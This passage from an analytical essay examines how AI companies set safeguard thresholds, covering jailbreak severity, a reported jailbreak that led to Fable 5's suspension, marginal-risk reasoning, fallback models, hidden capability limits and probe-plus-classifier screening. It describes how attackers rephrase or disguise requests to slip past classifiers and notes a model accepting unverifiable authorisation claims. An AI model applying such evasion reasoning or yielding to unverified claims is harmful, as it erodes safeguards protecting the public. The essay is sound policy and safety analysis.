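With the margin, the jailbreak unlocks only the probably benign request, which the company would have been happy to answer. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, although it also uses the term for some that reach ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only a specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. In the example, a jailbreak that lowered the score by 55 points would bring the harmful request down to 25, and the margin would not stop it. A margin therefore protects well against small failures of the classifier but poorly against large ones. At the end of June, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor and knew of no universal one.

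Real jailbreaks vary in how much they lower a classifier's score, and a clever disguise may work far better on some requests than on others. The breadth of the biology block helped here, because posing as a vaccine researcher gains an attacker little if the classifier also diverts vaccine research. The attacker has to hide that the request is about biology at all, and it is much harder to do that and still get a useful answer.

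### How a large loss lowers the threshold

The treatment threshold, H / (B + H), shows why a company might accept so many false positives. B is the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, and H is the cost of diverting a harmless request. The company should divert any request whose chance of leading to a catastrophe is above the threshold. If diverting a request costs $1, the threshold is about 1 in a million for a loss of $1 million and about 1 in 10 trillion for a loss of $10 trillion. As *L* grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and the company should divert any request with any chance of contributing to the catastrophe.

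The threshold becomes too low to use well before that point, because no classifier can tell a request with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of leading to disaster from one with a 1 in 100 trillion chance. A company that accepts the larger figures for *L* cannot approve individual biology questions, so it has to block nearly the whole subject.

Past experience is also a poor guide to *L*. Suppose that of every 1,000 cases of misuse, 999 cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 trillion. The average is about $10 billion, but a company that has seen 500 cases has a 61% chance of having seen only small ones. It would then estimate the average at $10,000, which is a million times too low.

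Losses like these are called heavy-tailed, because the rare extreme cases make up much of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

(*x*₀ / *x*)^α,

where *x*₀ is the smallest possible loss and α, the tail index, is lower for heavier tails. With an α of 3, the worst 1% of cases account for about 5% of the total loss. With an α of 1.1, they account for about 66%. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, and the average of past cases never settles down however many the company collects.

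The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about climate change in 2009. He showed that when data on extreme outcomes are scarce, a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on the analyst's assumptions about the worst ones. Nobody knows how quickly the probability of harm from AI-assisted misuse of biology falls as the harm gets larger, but a pandemic is the kind of outcome that would produce a heavy tail, in which the probability falls slowly.

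A period without a catastrophe is weak evidence either that a safety margin is unnecessary or that it works. Anthropic (2026) reported that only one of the notable cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved misuse of Fable or Mythos, and that case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. But if the risk of a catastrophe without safeguards were 1 in 500 a year, an average of 499 years in 500 would pass without one.

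### Attackers who try again

The formula for blocks per harm prevented treats each malicious request as a separate event that the classifier catches with a fixed probability. This may be reasonable for someone who asks once and gives up. But in 2025, Anthropic expected that anyone using a model to develop a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

A classifier with 95% recall can give almost perfect protection or be a minor nuisance, depending on how the attacker behaves. If an attacker needs answers to 30 requests and gets one independent try at each, the chance that all 30 get through is about 1 in 10³⁹. If the attacker can rephrase each request until it works, getting all 30 through takes about 600 tries on average. If the first phrasing that works also works for all the other requests, it takes about 49.

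A wide safety margin helps because fewer phrasings of a harmful request get past it. Fable also tells users when it has handed their request to another model, which is fair to legitimate users but shows attackers which attempts failed. Each failure would reveal more if the classifier blocked a narrow range of requests with a precise boundary. Repeated failures also give Anthropic a chance to notice the attacker through monitoring. The company does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

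This defence is weaker if the attacker needs only one answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, that a group developing a weapon might be stuck on just one or a few problems, so a single exchange could help it substantially. A narrow jailbreak could then be very dangerous if it happened to unlock the right answer. This is a reason to block broadly and not to rely on monitoring that detects attackers only after many failed attempts.

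### Releasing the model or withholding it

At launch, all of Fable's classifiers together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Critics compared this with an ideal Fable that diverted 1% or none. Mowshowitz defended the launch, replying that no such model was available in June and that the practical alternative was to give everyone Opus in every session.

Suppose that users have 100 million sessions in the eight weeks after launch, and that each session is worth $1 more with Fable than with Opus. Releasing Fable with the wide margin gains them $95 million. A perfect classifier would have gained them $100 million, so the wide margin cost them $5 million. Waiting eight weeks for the perfect classifier would have cost them the full $100 million, 20 times as much. Biologists got much less out of the launch than other users, but they could still use Opus as before.

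The comparison is convincing for users, but it leaves out the risk to everyone else. Even with its safeguards, Fable carried some risk that Opus did not. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a gain of $95 million justifies the launch only if it adds less than about a 1 in 105,000 chance of one. If the loss were unlimited, no gain to users could justify the launch. Anyone who defends the wide margin by treating the loss as infinite must therefore also oppose the launch. Anthropic's decision makes sense only if the loss is very large but limited, and the classifiers remove most of the added risk.

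The comparison also doesn't establish how wide the margin should be, because a Fable that diverted 90% of sessions would still have been better for users than no Fable. Once a better classifier exists, the alternative to the old margin is Fable with a narrower margin, rather than Opus for everyone. Keeping the old margin is then justified only if the extra requests it diverts are dangerous enough to be worth losing. Mowshowitz accepts this, and wanted Anthropic to reduce the share of diverted sessions to 1% and then 0.1%. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology block but continued to divert professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

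A better argument for starting with a wide margin than the comparison with Opus is that a company can correct the mistake of blocking too much. If it loosens the block a few weeks later, its users will have lost a few weeks of better answers. But if it blocks too little, it cannot take back instructions it has already given to an attacker. So while the company is still learning how dangerous a model is, it has reason to err toward blocking too much. The argument weakens as the company learns more, and users lose more good answers the longer the wide margin stays in place.

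### Limiting the loss and counting the delay

This reasoning is dangerous because it can justify anything. If the loss is unlimited, a company should also divert questions about cooking, since one of them might conceivably help a poisoner. Someone could equally claim that the next blocked question would have led to a cure that saved billions of lives, and if that benefit is unlimited, the company should not block the question.

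The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible danger before anyone has proved it. He points out that precautions also carry risks, so the principle taken literally forbids them too. He gives the example of drug approval, where strict testing protects patients from unsafe drugs but also delays drugs that would have saved them. Fable's biology block has the same problem. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. If researchers elsewhere could do the same, keeping the model from them would lead to deaths.

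A defender of the wide margin can answer by putting limits on both the loss and its probability. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's risk assessment does this for new biological weapons. It considers damage at least ten times that of COVID-19 possible, but human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. It then breaks the probability into three steps:

- a given group attempts to develop such a weapon: 1% to 10%
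- the attempt succeeds: 1% to 10%
- someone uses the weapon or it escapes, per decade: 5% to 20%

Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Ten such groups would produce Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low. He would expect far more than 10% of large states to try if they believed they could succeed, and he considers the estimate for use or escape far too low given the historical record. He also distrusts a calculation that makes an event look unlikely by multiplying several unlikely steps. His criticism could change the range a lot, but it concerns particular numbers, so evidence could in principle narrow the disagreement. If the loss were treated as infinite, there would be no such estimates to debate.

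With limits in place, the harm from delaying medical research can be measured on the same scale. Everything in the following example is invented except Anthropic's range. A catastrophe would kill 100 million people. Keeping the wide margin for a year, instead of a narrower one, removes 1% of that year's risk. It also causes a one-month delay to a treatment that would save 12,000 lives a year, so 1,000 more people die.

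| Risk of catastrophe per decade | Expected lives saved by the margin in a year | Lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 1,000 |

The margin is worth keeping at the top of Anthropic's range and clearly harmful at the bottom, with a break-even point of 1 in 100 per decade. If trusted access let the researchers who most need the model get around the block, cutting the delay to three days, the break-even point would fall to about 1 in 1,000. It may be easier to reduce the margin's harm this way than to settle how likely a catastrophe is.

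The 1% is probably the hardest input to estimate. A margin can only remove risk that comes through the public product, and attackers may have other routes. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. Anthropic also cites such states among its reasons for blocking so broadly. If they account for most of the risk and would steal the model anyway, the margin saves far fewer lives than the total risk suggests.

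Because these inputs change, a company should also set a date for reviewing the margin. At launch, Anthropic promised to narrow the biology block as soon as possible but gave no deadline. A review can widen the margin as well as narrow it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the new model was more capable, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Even so, the updated safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. A fixed date would require the company to show at each review that the margin's benefits still outweigh its harms, even if the users it harms have stopped complaining and gone back to the older model.

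## The case that a restriction must show it adds protection

A safeguard can block every dangerous request sent to one company's model and still prevent no harm if the people it blocks get the same help elsewhere. On this view, a company should restrict its model only where doing so makes harm less likely overall, given every other tool people can use, including search engines, security software, rival models and models that anyone can download.

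### How substitutes shrink the benefit

The formula for blocks per harm prevented used *M*, the share of malicious sessions that would lead to harm, and assumed that a blocked attacker gives up. Suppose instead that some attackers turn to the next best tool, and let *M*₀ be the share of malicious sessions that would lead to harm even if the company blocked them. Then

ARR = *p* × recall × (*M* − *M*₀).

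In the earlier worked example, the company blocked about 10.5 million legitimate sessions for each harm it prevented. If 90% of the harm would happen anyway with another tool, that figure rises to 105 million, and if 99% would happen anyway, it rises to about 1 billion. The classifier's recall is 95% in all three cases.

Legitimate users can switch too. A programmer whose question is blocked may lose only a minute by taking it to a rival's product. If switching removes half the benefit of blocking attackers and half the harm of blocking everyone else, their ratio stays the same, and so does the treatment threshold. The argument against a restriction is therefore strongest where attackers can switch more easily than legitimate users, or where the safeguard has drawbacks that switching doesn't reduce, such as the need to screen every request. This may well be the case in cybersecurity. Edgard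 Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

Blocking can even make things worse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but nobody can monitor a downloaded model on an attacker's own computer. If blocked attackers switch to downloaded models and become harder to catch, *M*₀ may be higher than *M*, which would make the ARR negative.

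### From open models to company rules

The idea comes from the debate over open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a policy brief that recommended judging these models against closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this into a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. The analyst should

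- specify the threat and the likely attackers
- estimate the risk that exists without open models
- describe the existing defences
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk
- ask how easily society could defend against the addition
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, six were incomplete. Their own preliminary analysis shows that asking about marginal risk can support a restriction as well as undermine one. They found a low marginal risk from using open models to search for software flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools for that. But they found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and the adapted model is much easier for non-experts to use than Photoshop.

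The answers also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people little more access to information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Two years later, Anthropic was much less sure that its models added so little. And according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools.

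Some companies have written the idea into their safety rules. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI considers the risk from other developers' models when judging whether its own safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework and may change the clause.

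Google DeepMind uses a different baseline for its cyberattack threshold, which depends on the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The choice of baseline matters because small additions accumulate. If ten new models in a row each raise the risk of some harm by 10% over the level before, each looks like a minor addition to what already exists, but the risk after the tenth is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

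### The suspension of Fable 5

Soon after Fable 5's launch on June 9, 2026, Amazon researchers found prompts that made the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials on June 11 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The next evening, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

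Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws in it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws Amazon reported. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who campaigned against the controls, told Tech Policy Press that he had seen no evidence of Fable doing anything that other public models could not.

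Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

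By Anthropic's account, the new classifier achieves a very large relative reduction but little absolute benefit. Suppose attackers using the technique on Fable would cause 100 harms a year, and the classifier blocks 99% of them but wrongly flags an extra 100,000 coding requests. All of these numbers except the 99% are invented.

| Blocked attackers who give up | Harms per year with the classifier | Harms prevented | Extra false positives per harm prevented |
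|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 99 | About 1,000 |
| 5% | 95 | 5 | About 20,000 |
| None | 100 | 0 | No benefit |

A company that measured only its own model would report a 99% reduction in every row. Anthropic's tests suggest that the true figure was near the bottom of the table. Fable's blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that reproduced the exploit, so an attacker might not even have to leave the app. The classifier may still have been worth having just because it helped to bring Fable back.

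### The government's reasons

Officials disagreed with Anthropic about what the technique could do. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). If so, no other public model was a substitute. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. We Got This Covered reported that, according to a White House official, the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

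Another reason was concern about who might use the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos, a source told Albergotti in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

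The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic cooperated. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak, but a source close to the company denied this. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the government had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

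Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons when it acted, which makes its side hard to check. The claim that the technique gave access to everything the safeguards blocked seems doubtful. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

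But Anthropic's tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable. Weaker models can match an easy demonstration even if the same technique would also have worked on harder targets. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the technique also unlocked abilities no other model offered, which would have caused another 1,000 harms a year. Blocking it would then prevent about 10 expected harms a year, even if every attacker in the table switched to another model. So even a fairly small chance of such abilities could justify the classifier.

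The suspension needs a much stronger justification, because it took Fable away from everyone for every purpose. The previous section supposed that eight weeks of Fable were worth $95 million more to users than Opus, so 19 days without it would have cost them about $32 million. Stopping the technique for that time would have prevented about half a harm in expectation, so the suspension was justified only if each harm was worse than a loss of about $62 million. Few ordinary break-ins cost that much, but a foreign intelligence service's attack on a power grid could. The case for the suspension therefore depends on whether Fable could have given such an attacker something the attacker didn't already have.

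Anthropic objected that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases, because every company's safeguards have some narrow weakness. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria: how many kinds of attack a jailbreak helps with, how little effort it takes to use, how easily someone could find it, and how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Amazon's technique would score low on the last criterion, at least on the evidence Anthropic has published.

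### Whether restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, that asked the government to reverse the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the controls would hurt defenders more than attackers, because the models help people find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

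There is some good evidence that defenders benefit from such models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in one version of Firefox. The internet company Cloudflare tested the model on its own live code and found that the model could combine minor bugs and write code to check whether attackers could exploit them.

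However, both companies used a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Their results are a good argument for trusted access, but a weaker one for letting everyone use the same abilities. Fable's public version already blocked much of this work, so defenders probably lost less when Fable was suspended than when Mythos was. The number of flaws fixed also does not show how many attacks Mozilla prevented, because that depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have found first.

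Either attackers or defenders could have the advantage. Kapoor and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But defenders have better access to their own systems and can scan code before attackers see it. When Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the marginal risk was low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Taking a tool away from both sides undermines that assumption if attackers have substitutes that defenders can't use.

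Defenders also have to repair what they find, so a hospital with no security staff gains little from a list of its weaknesses, while an attacker can use the same list at once. An open letter on cyber defence published by OpenAI asks AI companies to provide funding, training and hands-on support along with access to models, especially for poorly resourced operators of critical infrastructure. A delay in public release could be useful to those organisations if somebody helps them fix their systems in the meantime.

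### If every company reasons this way

Judging each restriction by what it adds lets every company argue that its own restrictions are unnecessary because attackers could get the same help from another company. If all of them act on this argument, none restricts anything, and attackers can get help everywhere.

This can happen even if companies care only about the public good. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and attackers using them would cause 100 harms a year. Each company could add a classifier that catches 95% of attackers but whose false positives do as much damage as 20 harms. A blocked attacker tries the other model once.

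| Companies with a classifier | Harms per year | Damage from false positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Both | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The first company to add a classifier makes things worse if the other has none, but if both add one, they halve the total damage. The same classifier therefore has an ARR of either zero or 90 harms a year, depending on what the other company does. In practice, a company that acts alone may also lose customers to its rival.

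OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival whose release triggers a change would limit the damage. If every company made and kept such a promise, none would have weaker safeguards than the least protective developer, but all of them could end up with safeguards almost as weak.

Common minimum thresholds would address the problem more directly. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum with a shared method of measurement, derived from a model of expected harm. Any company would be free to exceed the minimum. They note that the companies already recognise the need for joint action. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

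A common floor has limits too. The proposed figures for cyberattacks rest largely on the researchers' own assumptions, and they found the evidence on biology too thin to set a figure. Enforcing a floor would require an oversight body with the power to audit and penalise companies. Even with an agreement in place, developers cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded. A floor would therefore help most with abilities that no unrestricted model has yet.

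Until there is one, a single company should be strictest where its model is ahead of all the others. Attackers it blocks have no equal substitute, so its safeguards have close to their full effect. If it dropped them, attackers blocked by other companies could switch to its model, making those companies' safeguards less useful. Where several unrestricted models can do the same thing, it should loosen any block that burdens many legitimate users and keep only those that have very little downside.

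To tell these cases apart, the company has to test what attackers can get from rival products with the rivals' safeguards switched on. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections than before. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). For an attacker blocked by Anthropic, Astra is a substitute only to the extent that Astra's protections fail. Results can change with each major release or new jailbreak, so the company should repeat the tests. It should also require stronger evidence of a substitute before loosening a block on biological weapons than before loosening one on minor software flaws, because a mistake about biological weapons would do far more harm.

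A company can also announce that it will add a safeguard if its rivals do the same. In the example with two companies, the first company loses nothing by making this promise while the other has no classifier. The promise also gives the other company a reason to add one, because doing so would then cut the total damage from 100 to 50 instead of raising it to 120.

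## The case for changing the safeguard instead of moving the threshold

A better safeguard can prevent more harm while also burdening fewer users, whereas moving a cut-off trades one of these aims against the other. On this view, a company should look for better safeguards before it argues about thresholds. Arguments about where to set a cut-off usually assume that the company can only answer a request or block it, but it may have other options, just as a doctor who is unsure whether a patient needs a risky drug can order a test or try a milder treatment.

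### When to test first

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, by Pauker and Kassirer, sets two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold. The test's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including its errors, only between the two.

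Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, obtains both by comparing the expected costs of three strategies. Let B and H have the same meanings as before, let *T* be the cost of the test, and let FPR be its false positive rate. The costs per patient are

- doing nothing: *p* × B
- treating without a test: (1 − *p*) × H
- testing, then treating anyone who tests positive: *p* × (1 − recall) × B + (1 − *p*) × FPR × H + *T*.

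Testing costs the same as doing nothing at the

testing threshold = (FPR × H + *T*) / (recall × B + FPR × H),

and the same as treating everyone at the

test-treatment threshold = ((1 − FPR) × H − *T*) / ((1 − recall) × B + (1 − FPR) × H).

For an AI company, the test can be a check of who the user is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving a malicious applicant full access to a model's biology abilities causes an expected loss of $1 million, and denying it to a legitimate applicant costs that person $1,000. Verification costs $20 per applicant, including the applicant's time, and rejects 90% of malicious applicants and 5% of legitimate ones.

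Without verification, the company should deny access to any group in which more than about 1 user in 1,000 is malicious. If it can verify applicants, it should admit everyone in groups where fewer than about 1 in 12,900 is malicious (the testing threshold), deny everyone in groups where more than about 1 in 110 is (the test-treatment threshold), and verify applicants in groups between the two.

Verification helps most where the threshold is hardest to settle. If exactly 1 applicant in 1,000 is malicious, letting everyone in costs $1,000 per applicant and turning everyone away costs $999, so the choice hardly matters. Verifying applicants costs about $170 each. But if only one in a million is malicious, as might be true of ordinary chatbot users, verification costs about $70 per person and open access only $1.

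The same formulas give the most that a company should ever pay for a test:

(recall − FPR) × B × H / (B + H).

In the example this is about $850 per applicant. A test that malicious users pass as easily as everyone else is worth nothing. A user's statement that she works for a hospital is worth almost nothing as a test, because an attacker can type the same sentence. Models sometimes act on such statements anyway. Anthropic found in tests that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

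### Fallback and safe completions

Answering a flagged request with a weaker model is a milder safeguard than refusing it. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. In the threshold formula, H falls from the value of the whole answer to the difference in value between the two models' answers. B may fall too, because the weaker model can still give an attacker some help.

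Suppose an answer from Fable is worth $10 to a legitimate user and one from Opus is worth $8. A malicious request causes an expected loss of $1 million if Fable answers it and $100,000 if Opus does. A company that could only answer or refuse should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being malicious. With fallback available, there are three ranges:

| Chance that the request is malicious | Best response |
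|---|---|
| Below 1 in 450,000 | Fable answers |
| 1 in 450,000 to 1 in 12,500 | Opus answers |
| Above 1 in 12,500 | Refusal |

Fallback therefore justifies intervening in more requests than refusal would, since each intervention burdens the user less. With fallback, the share of sessions that trigger a safeguard is also a poor measure of how much it burdens users. On these numbers, diverting 5% of legitimate requests to Opus burdens users as much as refusing 1% of them.

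Fable 5 launched with a similar structure for biology. According to its revised system card (Anthropic (2026)), the new classifiers were added to older ones that block harmful chemical and biological requests on all of the company's recent leading models. Only Anthropic's apps gave the milder response automatically, by sending flagged requests to Opus. Developers using the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, got a refusal with a reason by default and had to set up fallback themselves.

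How much a legitimate user loses depends heavily on the task. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from Anthropic, compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, which now answers the diverted biology questions. With tools, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Opus 5 scored 63.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. On a benchmark of longer scientific tasks that the model carries out itself, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. Neither benchmark consists only of biology, but the results suggest that a student with a textbook question loses little from fallback, while a research group may lose nearly half of what Fable 5.1 could do for it.

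The fallback model also limits how much the safeguard can protect, because users can still get any dangerous help the fallback will give. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5.1's safeguards triggered so consistently that the model performed almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8, and the company concluded that Fable gave attackers no uplift beyond Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's safe completions change what the answer contains, but the same model still writes it. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as training a model to stay safe while offering a short explanation and acceptable alternatives, whereas older training mainly taught it when to refuse. Someone who asks how to write a convincing phishing email might get an explanation of how such emails fool people and how to spot them, but no finished email.

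If an answer contains nothing an attacker could use, the company can give it to everyone without estimating *p*, so the user's intent matters less. But an answer meant to be safe can still contain something harmful. Kwon and colleagues measure this as a leakage rate, the share of unsafe answers among those that offer an alternative. Suppose a model offers an alternative to 80% of harmful requests and 5% of these alternatives are unsafe. Then 76% of its answers to harmful requests are safe alternatives, and 4% give the attacker something useful. An attacker who makes 30 independent attempts would have a 71% chance of getting at least one such useful answer.

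Kwon and colleagues' method adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, so that the answer begins as a refusal and then turns towards a safe alternative. In two small open models, it produced more constructive answers to harmful requests without making the models less useful for harmless ones. That is encouraging for general users, but a toxicologist may need the details that a safe answer omits.

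### Fable 5's hidden limits

Users could see when Fable 5 handed a biology question to Opus, but at launch they could not see when another safeguard limited its help with building frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the model's 319-page system card. Fable would still answer requests about work such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. It could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

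The aim was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build similarly dangerous systems without similar safeguards. Researchers reacted angrily within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Making the restriction visible would not answer Howard's objection, which is to the restriction itself.

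The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It explained, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be more robust. A hidden one could be narrower, and Anthropic could ship it sooner with very few false positives. Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers.

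The trade-off was real, but Anthropic's 0.03% figure counted only the requests it altered. A user who sees a fallback can try another model or report a mistake. Without a notice, she may spend days looking for a fault in her own code, or drop a good idea because the model's version of it performed badly. Everyone else doing similar work also has to wonder whether a disappointing answer is sabotage or an ordinary error.

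Mowshowitz argues that having people worry about 3% of requests would be far worse than a visible fallback in 0.3%. His percentages are hypothetical, but they allow a rough comparison if we assume that every flagged request is legitimate and that a visible fallback costs the user $1.

| Per million requests | Hidden limits | Visible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Requests affected | 300 | 3,000 |
| Requests that users doubt | 30,000 | 0 |
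| Cost of visible fallbacks | $0 | $3,000 |
| Cost of doubt, at 10 cents each | $3,000 | $0 |

If extra checking costs 10 cents for each doubted request, the hidden version costs as much as the visible one, before counting any damage from the 300 weakened answers. Even if nobody doubted their requests, the hidden version would be worse when a secretly weakened answer cost its user more than $10, which is less than the cost of an hour of most engineers' time.

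Hiding a safeguard also makes it harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken flags and uses the reports to tune its classifiers, but users can't report flags they never see. Outsiders could not check the 0.03% figure either, and Mowshowitz notes that many people confidently claimed the true rate was much higher.

A defender of hidden limits can point out, as Mowshowitz himself does, that all AI companies already train their models to hold back in ways users don't notice. Hiding a limit is also more useful against someone building a weapon, who learns from every visible block, than against a rival's engineer. Still, a company can keep part of that advantage while being open about refusals. Fable's API now returns the general category of a refusal, so a legitimate user learns what happened but not how close the request came to the cut-off.

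### Screening in two stages

Better information about a request changes *p* but not B or H. Anthropic screens Fable 5.1's traffic for cybersecurity misuse in two stages. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes on whatever seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model trained as a classifier then examines that traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. The probe adds little computation because it uses calculations the main model has already made.

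In the earlier example, a single classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate screened sessions, one in a million of which was malicious. Suppose instead that a probe first flags 99% of malicious sessions and 5% of legitimate ones. The classifier then blocks 97% of the malicious sessions it receives and 4% of the legitimate ones.

| Stage | Chance that a remaining flagged session is malicious | Malicious sessions flagged | Legitimate sessions flagged |
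|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 1 in 1 million | – | – |
| After the probe | About 1 in 50,000 | 99% | 5% |
| After the classifier | About 1 in 2,100 | 96% | 0.2% |

The break-even harm falls from $10.5 million to about $2.1 million. The expensive classifier also runs on only about one session in 20. At a tenth of a cent per check, it adds about $50,000 to the break-even harm, compared with about $1 million if it checked every session.

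The first stage is the weak point, because if an attacker disguises the subject well enough that the probe misses it, the request never reaches the classifier. A company should therefore set the probe to flag even doubtful requests and use the classifier to make finer distinctions.

Sometimes the task itself helps distinguish defenders from attackers. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which they usually distribute it. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code to their own systems and attackers often don't. The distinction is imperfect, since anyone can read open-source code, but users don't have to do anything extra or prove their identity.

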